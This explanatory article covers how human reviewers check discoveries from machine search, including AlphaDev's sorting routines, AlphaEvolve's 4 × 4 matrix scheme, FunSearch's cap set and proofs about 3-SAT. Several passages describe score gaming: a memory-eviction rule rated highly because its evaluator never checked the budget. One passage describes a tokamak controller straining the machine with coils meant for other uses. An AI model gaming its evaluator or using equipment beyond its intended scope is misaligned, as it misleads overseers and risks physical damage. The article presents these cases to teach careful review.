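# How human reviewers evaluate algorithms and designs discovered by machine search

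## What machine search produces and what a reviewer must decide

Machine search automatically proposes many candidate solutions to a problem, scores each one and builds on the best. Engineers and scientists use it to find short programs, training algorithms, neural network architectures, chip layouts, laboratory experiments and mathematical objects. The resulting artifact often looks nothing like what a specialist would have made, which makes it difficult to review. An odd feature may be the discovery itself, or it may result from a mistake in the scoring.

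The physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program called MELVIN to design experiments in quantum optics. MELVIN combined virtual laboratory components (lasers, beam splitters, crystals that emit pairs of photons), calculated the quantum state each set-up would produce, and reported those with the entanglement Krenn wanted. A pair of photons entangled in three dimensions is, loosely, a pair that will turn out both red, both green or both blue. Krenn allowed the program two crystals, each producing one such pair, so he expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. MELVIN returned a state with ten. Krenn recalled in Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived* that his first thought was "My program has a bug because the solution cannot exist."

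The program had no bug, but Krenn needed a few days of discussion with his doctoral adviser, Anton Zeilinger, to understand what it had done. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which collects 26 accounts of surprising machine behaviour, includes his account. He had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair of photons. The program instead arranged the light paths so that either crystal could have produced all the photons, and nothing revealed which one had. This ambiguity made the additional entanglement possible. Leonard Mandel's group had used the same technique in 1991, in a much simpler experiment that Krenn did not know about.

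His suspicion was still reasonable, because a fault in the simulator could have produced the same printout. How well can people tell, from an artifact and the tests they can run on it, whether they have a discovery or a hidden flaw?

### The search loop

A search begins with a space of candidates, such as all machine-code programs of up to twelve instructions or all Python functions that take a given input. A proposer picks candidates from the space, and an evaluator, usually a piece of code, scores each one. A selection rule keeps some of the high scorers, and the proposer uses them to make new candidates. This loop repeats until time or money runs out.

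Proposers differ a good deal. MELVIN at first assembled components at random; Krenn then let it add every useful set-up to its toolbox for later reuse. In reinforcement learning, the proposer is a policy that learns by trial and error to favour choices that score well. For programs, researchers now commonly use a language model, which receives a few good programs and writes a variation on them. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) point out in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* that users of older genetic programming had to design the permitted mutations by hand for each problem, whereas a language model has learned common patterns from human code.

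In symbols, the search returns

ŷ = the candidate y in S with the highest e(y),

where S is the set of candidates tried and e is the evaluator's score. The user wants something else, a high value of the true quality q. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, calls the discrepancy between the two the proxy-quality gap and notes that nobody can compute q in practice. (If they could, they would use it as the evaluator.) Put both on one scale and write e(y) = q(y) + δ(y), so that δ is the evaluator's error on candidate y. Let y* be the candidate in S that is truly best. Because ŷ has the top score, e(ŷ) ≥ e(y*), and rearranging gives

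q(y*) − q(ŷ) ≤ δ(ŷ) − δ(y*).

The left side is the quality lost by trusting the score. An error that inflates every candidate's score equally cancels out, so the loss comes from errors that favour some candidates over others. A longer search has more chances to find such an error.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes the same process in words, following a hypothesis of Wang and colleagues. An evaluation compresses a complex goal into a limited signal, as when a test suite checks only some of a program's requirements, and optimization then amplifies the signal's errors. A single number can still preserve the ordering that a task needs, so compression alone does not cause the problem.

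In a simple case from *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), researchers were evolving rules for deciding which entries a language model should drop from its working memory when space runs short. The search found a rule that dropped nothing but scored well, because the evaluator never checked that the retained entries fitted the memory budget. The researchers noticed only after they added a probe to inspect what the rule returned. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that selection can spread such an error, because a candidate with an inflated score can be chosen as a parent so often that the whole population ends up using the same trick.

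Much of the recent evidence comes from two Google DeepMind systems. The earlier one is FunSearch, described by Romera-Paredes and colleagues. The user writes an evaluator and a program skeleton, and a language model rewrites one function inside the skeleton, typically 10 to 20 lines. The system discards programs that crash, exceed their limits or give invalid output, and stores the rest in a database split into groups that evolve separately. It then shows the model two stored programs at a time and prompts it to write a better one. The published results took on the order of a million samples from the model.

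AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) works on entire files, up to hundreds of lines in any programming language. Its evaluations can run for hours on specialised hardware, and thousands of samples are enough. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. Google has also used it to schedule jobs in its data centres and to simplify a circuit in its AI chips. Novikov and colleagues note that tasks needing manual experiments are outside its scope, because the search cannot run without an automatic score.

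### Six questions for the reviewer

Machine search can produce a program, such as a sorting routine or a scheduling rule. It can also produce a neural network's architecture or an update rule, the formula a training algorithm uses to change a network's weights. Other searches produce physical designs, controllers for machines, mathematical objects or proofs. A reviewer can quickly read a twenty-line function but not a trained neural controller, yet the questions to answer are the same for every kind of artifact.

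- *Does it do the intended task?* The specification, meaning the statement of what the artifact should do, is rarely complete on paper. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts working with AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months uncovering the hidden constraints that would steer the system towards valid solutions. The memory rule that dropped nothing fails at this question.

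- *Is it correct on every input?* Tests cover the inputs that somebody thought to include.

- *Is the gain real?* This depends on the baseline, the existing method that serves as the yardstick, and on luck. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which introduces an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, contains two sorts of comparison. Its developers ran two other open systems under matched settings and budgets and did better on 6 of 9 problems. For AlphaEvolve itself they had only the published scores, which they matched or beat on 5 of 9 benchmarks. The matched comparison is the better evidence, because differences in budget cannot explain it. Even a fair baseline leaves the matter of chance: the team behind the memory rules had a single scaled-up run and conceded that it could not tell a robust improvement from a lucky lineage.

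- *Is it new?* MELVIN's trick was 25 years old or so, although nobody had connected it with high-dimensional entanglement. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, report a similar mixture. One four-dimensional construction from AlphaEvolve turned out, after trivial changes of variable, to agree with a published one everywhere outside a three-dimensional subspace. They had not given the system that publication.

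- *Why does it work?* An explanation can be worth more than the artifact. Once Krenn's group understood the ten-dimensional state, they could generalise the idea by hand.

- *Should anyone use it?* A reinforcement-learning controller for a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnets, kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists on the project had thought impossible. As Dharna and colleagues recount, it did so with coils meant for another purpose, and this put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new and asked the team not to run it again. The team took those coils out of the controller's reach and retrained it.

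A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next. For example, the tokamak controller met its objective on the real machine using a method no engineer had tried, but leaving it off was still the right decision.

### Why some claims are easier to check than to find

FunSearch's best-known result shows how favourable the reviewer's position can be. A cap set is a set of points in an n-dimensional grid, with coordinates 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line, or equivalently, no three distinct points sum to zero modulo 3. Mathematicians want the largest cap set and know its exact size only up to six dimensions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate the search space in eight dimensions at around 3^1,600, far too large for brute force. Only 4 of their 140 runs found the record set of 512 points.

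A laptop can check that set in a moment. Any two points determine the third that would complete a line, so a reviewer computes that third point for each of the 130,816 pairs and checks whether it is in the set. The reviewer need not trust the language model, the evaluator or Google. The list of points is a certificate, a finite piece of data that lets anyone confirm a claim by direct calculation. In the paper's words, problems of this kind are "easy to evaluate" but "hard to solve".

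However, a certificate proves only one claim. The 512 points prove that a cap set of that size exists, but ruling out one of size 513 would require a proof covering every collection of 513 points in the grid.

Claims about all inputs are harder to verify because no finite list of successes can prove them. One example is the claim that an algorithm solves every instance of the logic problem 3-SAT within a stated number of steps. Another comes from Georgiev and colleagues' work on Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction of a finite grid whose coordinates run modulo a prime p. They wanted general constructions that work for infinitely many primes, but AlphaEvolve's score was an average over many large primes.

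The mathematicians could hand more of the checking to machines in three dimensions than in four. In three dimensions, Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, produced a formula for the size of the set along with a proof. The mathematicians compared the formula with computed sizes at several primes, which gave them some confidence, and in one instance had another system, AlphaProof, turn the argument into a formal proof for Lean, software that checks every step. In four dimensions they had no exact formula to compare with the numbers, and the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so they checked it by hand.

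Claims about behaviour after deployment are harder still to check, and even a proof may not help. FunSearch also evolved a rule for online bin packing, where a program must put each item into a bin on arrival without knowing what comes next. The search used only small generated instances. On the largest instances of a standard benchmark, which were not used in the search, the rule needed 2.47% more bins than a theoretical lower bound, compared with 4.94% for the commonly used "best fit" rule. This held-out test is good evidence about instances like those in the benchmark. But whether the rule saves space in a particular warehouse next year depends on what people ship, which no one can calculate from the program's code.

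### From the superoptimizer to the systems of 2026

The practice of running quick tests during the search and a more careful check afterwards goes back at least to 1987, when Massalin's *Superoptimizer* described a program that finds the shortest machine code for a given function. The program tried every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on. One of its results computes the sign of a number, giving −1 for negative numbers, 0 for zero and 1 for positive numbers. Good programmers did this in six to eight instructions, using comparisons and conditional jumps. The superoptimizer found a version with four instructions and no jumps.

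One can understand the four instructions only by tracking the carry flag, a single bit in which the processor records an overflow. The program first doubles x, which moves its sign bit into the flag. It then subtracts a second register and the flag from that second register, which leaves −1 there if x was negative and 0 otherwise. Next it negates the doubled x, which sets the flag exactly when x was not zero. Finally, it doubles the second register and adds the flag, which gives −2 + 1 = −1 for negative x, 0 + 0 = 0 for zero and 0 + 1 = 1 for positive x.

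Massalin's first version compared programs by full Boolean logic, tested about 40 candidates a second, and could not get past three instructions. The later version ran each candidate on a small set of well-chosen inputs instead, which raised the speed to 50,000 candidates a second. For the sign function, the inputs were −1000, 0 and 456, followed by every number from −1024 to 1024. That is a tiny sample of the roughly 4.3 billion values a 32-bit register can hold, so Massalin also read the programs that passed by hand, and had yet to find a wrong one. The programs were easy to check this way because they were only 4 to 13 instructions long. Cox (2008), in *Superoptimizer*, makes the same assessment two decades later: passing the test does not guarantee that a sequence is correct, but the sequences are usually right and a person can verify them.

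Search has since moved to artifacts that nobody can check in an afternoon. Evolutionary algorithms produced antennas that flew in space, and reinforcement learning designed neural networks. FunSearch appeared in December 2023, and Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. Google Cloud later offered AlphaEvolve to outside customers in a private preview. Open-source counterparts soon followed, including OpenEvolve, CodeEvolve and EvoX, all cited in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026). By 2026 engineers were applying AlphaEvolve to specialised work such as computing on encrypted data with Google's AI chips (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). Dharna and colleagues note that AI systems have also autonomously solved some important open problems in mathematics.

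The newest searches look for research results, including results about AI itself. One of Akhbari's examples is an Automated Alignment Researcher, which tries to increase a numerical reward as it searches for methods of making AI systems behave as intended. Anyone overseeing such a system must answer the six questions above about work they did not do and may not have time to redo, and a wrong answer can affect the training of the next model. True quality can also take a long time to measure. For a system that improves its own successor, Akhbari defines it as how much better the successor is at producing a successor in turn, which can be seen only over a long horizon. Builders of research systems often do not publish what an overseer would need to check a result. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 such systems and found that 83% release their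 code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. The same share report any check that their findings are new, though the study's coders agreed less well on that item.

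## Checking results that can be tested completely: sorting routines and matrix multiplication

Sometimes a reviewer can settle whether a result is correct by testing every case that could make a difference. This is possible for two well-known groups of machine discoveries, the short sorting routines that DeepMind published in 2023 and the schemes for multiplying small matrices found by its systems AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve. Checking a three-item sort takes 13 test cases, and checking a scheme for 4 × 4 matrices takes 4,096 equations. Both sets of results passed. Later arguments were about speed, novelty and the programs that would use the new code.

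### What AlphaDev searched for

Sorting functions for long lists usually break the list into short pieces, so they repeatedly call routines that sort three, four or five items. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, trained a system called AlphaDev to write these short routines in assembly, the readable form of a processor's instructions. They set up the task as a single-player game in which AlphaDev adds one instruction to the program each turn, chosen from a subset of x86 instructions. A neural network guides its search through the possible continuations.

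The evaluator runs the program on a set of test sequences and scores its correctness by comparing each output with the correctly sorted sequence. The reward combines this score with a score for speed. For programs without branches (points where the processor jumps to different code depending on a comparison), the team scored speed by counting instructions, because length and running time were closely correlated. The correlation was weaker for programs with branches, so for those the team could also reward measured running time.

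| Routine | Instructions, AlphaDev | Instructions, earlier best |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 items | 17 | 18 |
| Exactly 4 items | 28 | 28 |
| Exactly 5 items | 42 | 46 |
| Up to 3 items | 21 | 33 |
| Up to 4 items | 37 | 66 |
| Up to 5 items | 63 | 115 |

The larger savings come from reorganising the work. The earlier routine for up to four items checked the list's length and jumped to a separate sort for that length. AlphaDev's version sorts the first three items whenever there are at least three, and if there is a fourth, it runs a simplified routine to put it in the correct position.

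Reinforcement learning was not essential for the fixed-length sorts. Mankowitz and colleagues also tried a random search that edits an existing program. It matched AlphaDev on all three sorts when it started from a near-optimal routine, but failed when it started from scratch.

### The instruction that AlphaDev dropped

The earlier best routines were sorting networks, which carry out a fixed sequence of compare-and-swap steps. Each step puts two values in order using four instructions: one copies a value into a spare register (a storage slot inside the processor), one compares the two values, and two move values only if the comparison came out a certain way. In *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond*, Danila Kutenin (2022) calculates the total number of instructions. Three items need three steps, so the program has 3 loads from memory, 12 instructions for the steps and 3 stores,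 for a total of 18. Four items need five steps and 28 instructions in total, and five items need nine steps and 46 instructions.

Call the three values A, B and C. The first compare-and-swap puts B and C in order, so that B ≤ C. The other two steps then use a spare register T:

1. Copy A into T.
2. Compare C with A.
3. If C < A, copy C into T. (T is now the smaller of the two.)
4. If C < A, copy A into C. (C is now the larger.)
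5. Copy T into A.
6. Compare T with B.
7. If T ≥ B, copy B into A.
8. If T < B, copy B into T.

At the end A holds the smallest value, T the middle one and C the largest. AlphaDev's program leaves out instruction 5.

Without the copy, A still holds its original value at instruction 6. If T ≥ B, instruction 7 overwrites A, so the missing copy doesn't matter. If T < B, A keeps its original value, which is correct because it equals T. T is the smaller of the original A and the original C, and the first step guaranteed B ≤ C, so T is less than C and must have come from A. In the notation of Mankowitz and colleagues, the network computes min(A, B, C) where min(A, B) is enough. They call this shortcut the AlphaDev swap move. A second shortcut, the copy move, similarly saves an instruction in an eight-item sort, using the fact that D ≥ min(A, C) at that point in the network.

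The program is now wrong if anyone uses those seven instructions without the first step. With the values 2, 2, 1, where B > C, instructions 1 to 4 leave T = 1 and C = 2. Instruction 5 would have saved the 1 in A. Without it, instruction 8 overwrites T with 2, and the output is 2, 2, 2, which is in order but no longer contains the 1.

Justine (2023), in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, ran into this requirement when translating DeepMind's published assembly listing into a function. Given 3, 1, 2, the function returned 2, 1, 3. The listing covered only the later steps of the sort, and the translation reversed the direction of the comparisons, so this version needed its last two items in descending order. Mankowitz and colleagues state in their text that a comparison of B and C comes first, but someone who copied only the listing would not have known this.

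### Why thirteen inputs are enough

The program only compares values and moves them around, so reviewers don't need to test all 2^192 possible lists of three 64-bit numbers, which would be impossible. Suppose two input lists have the same order pattern, such as the second value being smallest, the first in the middle and the third largest. The first comparison has the same result for both lists, so the program makes the same conditional moves. The registers still hold values from matching positions, so every later comparison also has the same result. A program that sorts one of the lists will therefore sort both.

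So one list for each pattern is a complete test. Three items have 13 patterns. All the values differ in 6 of them, exactly two are equal in another 6 (there are three ways to choose the tied pair, and the third item can be above or below it), and all three are equal in the last one. Four items have 75 patterns and five have 541. Testing a routine for any length from one to five therefore takes 1 + 3 + 13 + 75 + 541 = 633 runs, which take a computer almost no time.

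Tests with ties can catch errors that the other tests miss. If instruction 7 is changed to copy B only if T > B, instead of T ≥ B, the program still passes all six tests without ties, because lists of three different numbers never make T equal to B. It fails on exactly one of the 13 patterns, where the second and third items are equal and the first is larger. Given 2, 1, 1, it returns 2, 1, 2.

Pure sorting networks have an even shorter test. If a network sorts every list of zeros and ones, it sorts any list of the same length, so a three-item network needs only 8 runs. This shortcut isn't safe for programs like AlphaDev's, which may contain any mixture of comparisons and conditional moves. For example, a program could fail only when A < B < C, and the test would miss this error because no list of zeros and ones contains three different values.

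The argument from order patterns also fails for programs that calculate with their inputs. AlphaDev produced one such program, which decodes VarInt, a compact format for integers in Google's data files. It ran about three times as fast as the human version. Mankowitz and colleagues scored its correctness on 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses, but passing all 80 tests is much weaker evidence of correctness than passing 13 is for a three-item sort.

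### How the routines entered the C++ library

The sorting routines reached users before the paper appeared. LLVM is an open-source collection of compilers and libraries, and its C++ library includes std::sort, the standard C++ function for sorting a list. In January 2022, AlphaDev co-author Marco Gelmi submitted replacements for the library's three-, four- and five-item sorts. In the patch message, *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (2022), Gelmi reported faster sorting of random integers on Intel, AMD and Arm processors, for lists of up to 262,144 items.

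The reviewers' questions were mostly about the surrounding library. The maintainer Louis Dionne first asked whether the gains basically came from replacing branches with conditional moves. Arthur O'Dwyer noticed that the new code made unnecessary copies of the comparator, a function that callers can supply to decide which of two items comes first. An existing test should have failed, so O'Dwyer asked the authors to find out why it had not and to add a test that would. O'Dwyer later suggested holding the patch for a few months, partly because it altered that test so much and partly because a related function, ranges::sort, would soon need a lot of work.

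The hardest question concerned comparators that take a long time to run. The new routines avoid branches, but on average they call the comparator more often. The patch's authors were "pretty certain" that complicated comparators would make the new code slower than the old. In their test on Arm, the new code took about 14% longer to sort four items of a type that may or may not hold an integer. Dionne pointed out that there is no general way to determine within the library how long a comparator takes, and suggested restricting the new code to trivial comparators. He also asked for more tests, saying that the existing tests of std::sort "might be lacking quite a bit".

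The authors narrowed the patch, and Dionne accepted it on 6 April 2022, calling it "a no-brainer since we've made this more conservative". He also liked a new test that checks both that the output is in order and that it is a rearrangement of the input. A test for order alone would have accepted the 2, 2, 2 above. Nikolas Klauser committed the patch two days later.

LLVM's source code limits the new routines to numbers that take up no more space than a memory address, are stored next to each other, and are compared by plain "less than" or "greater than". According to a comment above the shortened step, its second and third arguments must already be in order.

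The library contains C++ code that the team derived from AlphaDev's assembly, and each compiler turns that C++ into its own instructions. Checking the 17 original instructions therefore does not check the ones a user will run. For sorting five items, the team chose a 43-instruction program over the 42-instruction one because the longer one gave more efficient C++.

### What the calling programs had assumed

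At about the same time, Google was preparing to replace the larger algorithm that std::sort uses for long lists. Kutenin, who worked on the change, explains that even a correct replacement could break programs that called the function, because std::sort does not guarantee the order of items that compare as equal. When a list is sorted by surname, for example, two people with the same surname may appear in either order. Programs had come to depend on the order the old code produced.

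To find these programs, Kutenin and his colleagues added a debugging mode that shuffles the list before sorting it, which should not affect a correct caller. After running all of Google's tests dozens of times, they found a couple of thousand that depended on the old order, and fixing them took about a year. In a few places they had to temporarily restore the old implementation so that teams could switch gradually.

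Some callers supplied invalid comparators. C++ requires a comparator to order items consistently. For instance, no item may come before itself, and if A comes before B, then B must not come before A. Kutenin found comparators that broke each of the rules. One of his examples runs normally on 30 items but can crash on 31, because the library sorted up to 30 simple items by one method and longer lists by another. Programmers who had tested only short lists saw nothing wrong. In all, the project found several hundred bugs.

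Floating-point data can break the rules even when the comparator is correct. NaN, the value that represents an undefined result such as 0/0, is neither less than nor greater than any number, so it counts as tied with every number in a sort. If 1 ties with NaN and NaN ties with 2, the rules require 1 to tie with 2, but 1 is less than 2. A list such as 1, NaN, 2 therefore fits none of the 13 order patterns, and the complete test doesn't cover it. C++ guarantees nothing about the result of sorting such a list.

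LLVM's maintainers had the same problem with another speed-up of std::sort. According to LLVM's change log, it could make programs with invalid comparators start reading memory outside their lists, so the maintainers removed it from version 16 of the library. Dionne then added checks to catch such reads, though he noted that 99.9% of users leave them switched off. Fully checking a comparator would require testing every group of three items, which takes far longer than sorting. Kutenin's team checked at most 20 items per call, and LLVM's debugging mode now checks up to 100.

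### What the 70% and 1.7% measured

Mankowitz and colleagues report that the new library routines were up to 70% faster for lists of five items and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000. These figures come from the library's own benchmarks, which time std::sort on random numbers before and after the change. *AI Builds Better Sorting Algorithms*, a news summary, reports that the time for five integers fell from 6.79 to 1.98 nanoseconds, a drop of 71%. For 262,144 integers, it fell from 61.4 to 60.8 nanoseconds, or 1%. These must be times per item, since no processor sorts that many integers in 61 nanoseconds. The gain is smaller for long lists because most of the work of sorting them happens outside the short sorts.

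The baseline matters more, because the old library routines were full of branches. Processors predict which way a branch will go and lose time when they are wrong, which happens often on random data. Ordinary branchless sorting networks of 18 and 46 instructions already existed and would have avoided the same wrong predictions. The 70% therefore combines the effect of switching to established branchless code with the effect of AlphaDev's discovery. Mankowitz and colleagues credit both. Kutenin thinks nearly all of the gain comes from removing branches. He explains that the processor can carry out the dropped copy alongside other work, so going from 18 to 17 instructions, or from 46 to 43, is unlikely to show up in a benchmark.

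The paper's comparison is fairer for the variable-length sorts, where the human versions already used branchless sorting networks. In measurements from 100 machines, AlphaDev's programs took 4% to 6% less time, which is a real improvement but much smaller than 70%.

Other people got mixed results when they put the routines into their own sorting programs. On one Intel machine, Justine's quicksort handled 255 megabytes a second with the short sorts and 275 without them. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) tested several combinations inside quicksort. On random lists of 10,000 items, using the networks for three to eight items gave a speed-up of about 1.25 times, which faded as the lists grew. Two narrower ranges gave almost no speed-up. On lists that were already sorted, the speed-up reached about 1.5 times.

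### Shorter and faster routines

Mankowitz and colleagues also claimed that no three-item sort could have fewer than 17 instructions. They supported this by searching a space of about 10^32 programs, using rules to skip many of them. The search took more than three days, and the method was infeasible for sorts of four or more items.

Within weeks, Neri published two counterexamples in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023). An exhaustive search proves a minimum only for the programs it covers. AlphaDev's game used a subset of x86 instructions and ruled out some kinds of program, such as those that read a memory location twice or make two comparisons in a row. Unless the enumeration contained an error, it did not cover Neri's shorter programs. In 2025 Ullrich and Hack returned to the problem of proving minimal lengths for such routines.

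Neri also wrote a plain C++ version that ran faster than AlphaDev's routine. In one test with the clang compiler, AlphaDev's routine took about 6% longer than Neri's after subtracting the test program's overhead. With gcc, it took 24% longer. These were individual runs on a shared online service, so the exact percentages aren't reliable. But newer releases of both compilers turned Neri's version into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, so the shortest program may not be the fastest even when there are no branches.

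The library's version could also be improved. In March 2024 an outside contributor proposed a rewrite to remove one more copy instruction from the compiled three-item sort (Ashouri, *Refactor `__cond_swap` and `__partially_sorted_swap`*). Klauser asked how this was an improvement, and in September he closed the proposal without giving a reason. His own simplification of the sorting code had been merged that August. Dionne reversed it within a month because it caused a slowdown. Klauser restored it in October because the slowdown affected short lists and the change had fixed an earlier slowdown on long lists. A later copy of LLVM's source still contains the shortened step from AlphaDev, which now also reports whether the items were already in order.

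### Matrix multiplication as a list of equations

Schemes for multiplying matrices also allow a complete check, for a different reason. To multiply two 2 × 2 matrices A and B in the usual way, one calculates each entry of the result C as a sum of two products, such as c11 = a11·b11 + a12·b21. There are four entries, so this takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

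```
m1 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)      c11 = m1 + m4 − m5 + m7
m2 = (a21 + a22) b11             c12 = m3 + m5
m3 = a11 (b12 − b22)             c21 = m2 + m4
m4 = a22 (b21 − b11)             c22 = m1 − m2 + m3 + m6
m5 = (a11 + a12) b22
m6 = (a21 − a11)(b11 + b12)
m7 = (a12 − a22)(b21 + b22)
```

These formulas look arbitrary, and reading them gives little idea of why they work. But anyone can check them by multiplying out the brackets. For c11 this gives

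```
m1:    a11b11 + a11b22 + a22b11 + a22b22
m4:    a22b21 − a22b11
−m5:   −a11b22 − a12b22
m7:    a12b21 + a12b22 − a22b21 − a22b22
```

and everything cancels except a11b11 + a12b21, as it should.

There are 16 ways to pair an entry of A with an entry of B, and the definition of matrix multiplication fixes how often each pair should appear in c11. Two pairs must each appear once, and the other 14 must not appear in the total. In this scheme, five of those 14 cancel out and nine never come up. Each pair gives one equation, so c11 has 16 equations and the four entries of C have 64 altogether. If all 64 hold, the scheme is correct for every pair of 2 × 2 matrices, because its formula for each entry of C is algebraically identical to the definition.

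The same check has a compact form that works for any size. Each product multiplies a combination of entries of A by a combination of entries of B, and contributes to certain entries of C. Three lists of coefficients therefore describe the r-th product: u_r for A, v_r for B and w_r for C. For m4, with entries in the order 11, 12, 21, 22, they are u = (0, 0, 0, 1), v = (−1, 0, 1, 0) and w = (1, 0, 1, 0). Multiplying every coefficient in u by every one in v and every one in w fills a 4 × 4 × 4 block of numbers. Mathematicians call a block built in this way a rank-one tensor. A scheme with R products is correct exactly when its R rank-one tensors add up to the block that defines matrix multiplication:

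u_1(p)·v_1(q)·w_1(s) + … + u_R(p)·v_R(q)·w_R(s) = t(p, q, s) for all p, q and s,

where t(p, q, s) is 1 if the product of entry p of A and entry q of B belongs in entry s of C, and 0 otherwise.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes how DeepMind turned the search for matrix multiplication schemes into a game for AlphaTensor, a relative of AlphaZero. The game starts from the tensor that represents matrix multiplication. Each move chooses one product and subtracts the corresponding rank-one tensor, and the aim is to reach a tensor of all zeros in as few moves as possible. A finished game gives a correct scheme, because reaching zero means that every equation the scheme must satisfy holds. The search has little to exploit, provided that the program subtracts correctly.

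The best known method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices used to take 49 multiplications. It cuts each matrix into four 2 × 2 blocks, applies Strassen's scheme to the blocks, and applies it again to each of the seven block products, for a total of 7 × 7 = 49. In 2022 AlphaTensor found a scheme with 47, but only for arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In that arithmetic the two sides of each equation only have to be both odd or both even, so the scheme does not work for ordinary numbers.

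In 2025 Novikov and colleagues announced that AlphaEvolve had found a scheme for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 products. Each matrix has 16 entries, so the scheme must satisfy 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations, 64 with a total of 1 and the rest with a total of 0. The scheme has 48 × 3 × 16 = 2,304 coefficients, too many to check by reading. A short program can substitute them into the equations in well under a second, using exact fractions so that rounding can't hide a small error. A single wrong coefficient would make at least one equation fail, because it changes the total wherever the other two coefficients of its product are not zero. The coefficients are a certificate, like the 512 points of FunSearch's cap set.

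### The older schemes with 46 products

Novikov and colleagues presented the scheme as the first improvement on Strassen's method for this case in 56 years. Readers soon pointed to schemes with only 46 multiplications, one published by Abraham Waksman in 1970 and another by Andreas Rosowski in 2019. Both are correct, but they depend on an assumption that AlphaEvolve's scheme does not make.

An earlier trick, which Shmuel Winograd published in 1968, shows what the assumption is. Take a row (x1, x2, …) of A and a column (y1, y2, …) of B. Then

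(x1 + y2)(x2 + y1) = x1x2 + x1y1 + y2x2 + y2y1.

Subtracting x1x2 and y2y1 from the product (x1 + y2)(x2 + y1) leaves x1y1 + y2x2, which equals the wanted x1y1 + x2y2 as long as y2x2 = x2y2. This takes one multiplication instead of two, plus the corrections x1x2 and y2y1. Every entry in the same row of C can share x1x2, and every entry in the same column can share y2y1. For 4 × 4 matrices, each of the 16 entries needs two such products, the rows need 8 corrections and the columns another 8. The total is 48 multiplications, the same as AlphaEvolve's. Waksman refined the method to use 46.

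The identity y2x2 = x2y2 always holds for ordinary numbers but usually fails for matrices. This matters because people want small schemes mainly as building blocks for multiplying larger matrices. To multiply two 16 × 16 matrices, for example, one can treat each as a 4 × 4 arrangement of 4 × 4 blocks and apply the scheme to the blocks. Winograd's trick then gives wrong answers, because it relies on swapping two blocks, which usually changes their product. The schemes of Strassen and AlphaEvolve still work, because they always keep the factor from A on the left and the factor from B on the right. A reviewer who compared only the multiplication counts, 48 and 46, would wrongly conclude that a better scheme than AlphaEvolve's had existed for 55 years. Checking the 4,096 equations wouldn't resolve the comparison either, because they describe only schemes in which each product takes one factor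 from A and one from B, and Winograd's trick uses products such as x1x2, which takes both from A.

A small saving grows when a scheme is applied repeatedly. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices with five levels of blocks takes 48^5 (about 255 million) multiplications with AlphaEvolve's scheme and 49^5 (about 282 million) with Strassen's, a saving of about 10%. Schemes that require the entries to commute can still help at the innermost level, where the entries are plain numbers.

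These totals leave out the additions, and fewer multiplications do not guarantee a faster program. AlphaEvolve's scheme also used complex coefficients. One complex multiplication takes three or four real ones, which for matrices of real numbers would cancel the reduction from 49 products to 48. In June 2025 Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic transformed the scheme into one that also has 48 products but uses only rational coefficients. Their version works wherever one can divide by 2, and a reviewer can check it with the same 4,096 equations.

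## Checking claims about every input: proofs, proof assistants and the 3-SAT algorithm

The complete tests for sorting routines and matrix schemes work because a finite list of cases covers every possible input. Many other claims can't be checked this way. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT, and their main claims were about running time on problems of unlimited size. No experiment can confirm such a claim, so a reviewer needs a proof. AI models had written the proofs too, and few people could follow them at first, so both companies also published formal versions for Lean, a proof assistant (software that checks proofs). Both passed Lean's checks, so the formal theorems are proved. Reviewers still had to check how closely those theorems matched what the companies had announced.

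### What the two companies proved

A 3-SAT problem consists of variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses. Each clause offers up to three alternatives, at least one of which must hold. For example, all three clauses of

(x or y or not z) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)

hold if x and z are true and y is false. The problem is to decide whether any choice of values makes every clause hold. With n variables there are 2^n choices, so trying them all takes twice as long for each extra variable. Better methods exist. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, mentions one that Monien and Speckenmeyer published in 1985, which takes about 1.618^n steps. That equals 2^(0.694n), so the growth is still exponential, but with a smaller constant in the exponent.

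In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this constant can't keep shrinking towards zero. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), as Williams describes it in *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, is that for some ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(εn). Most complexity theorists believed it and used it to argue that many other problems are hard. Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assume ETH or a stronger hypothesis, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), an article on a small news site.

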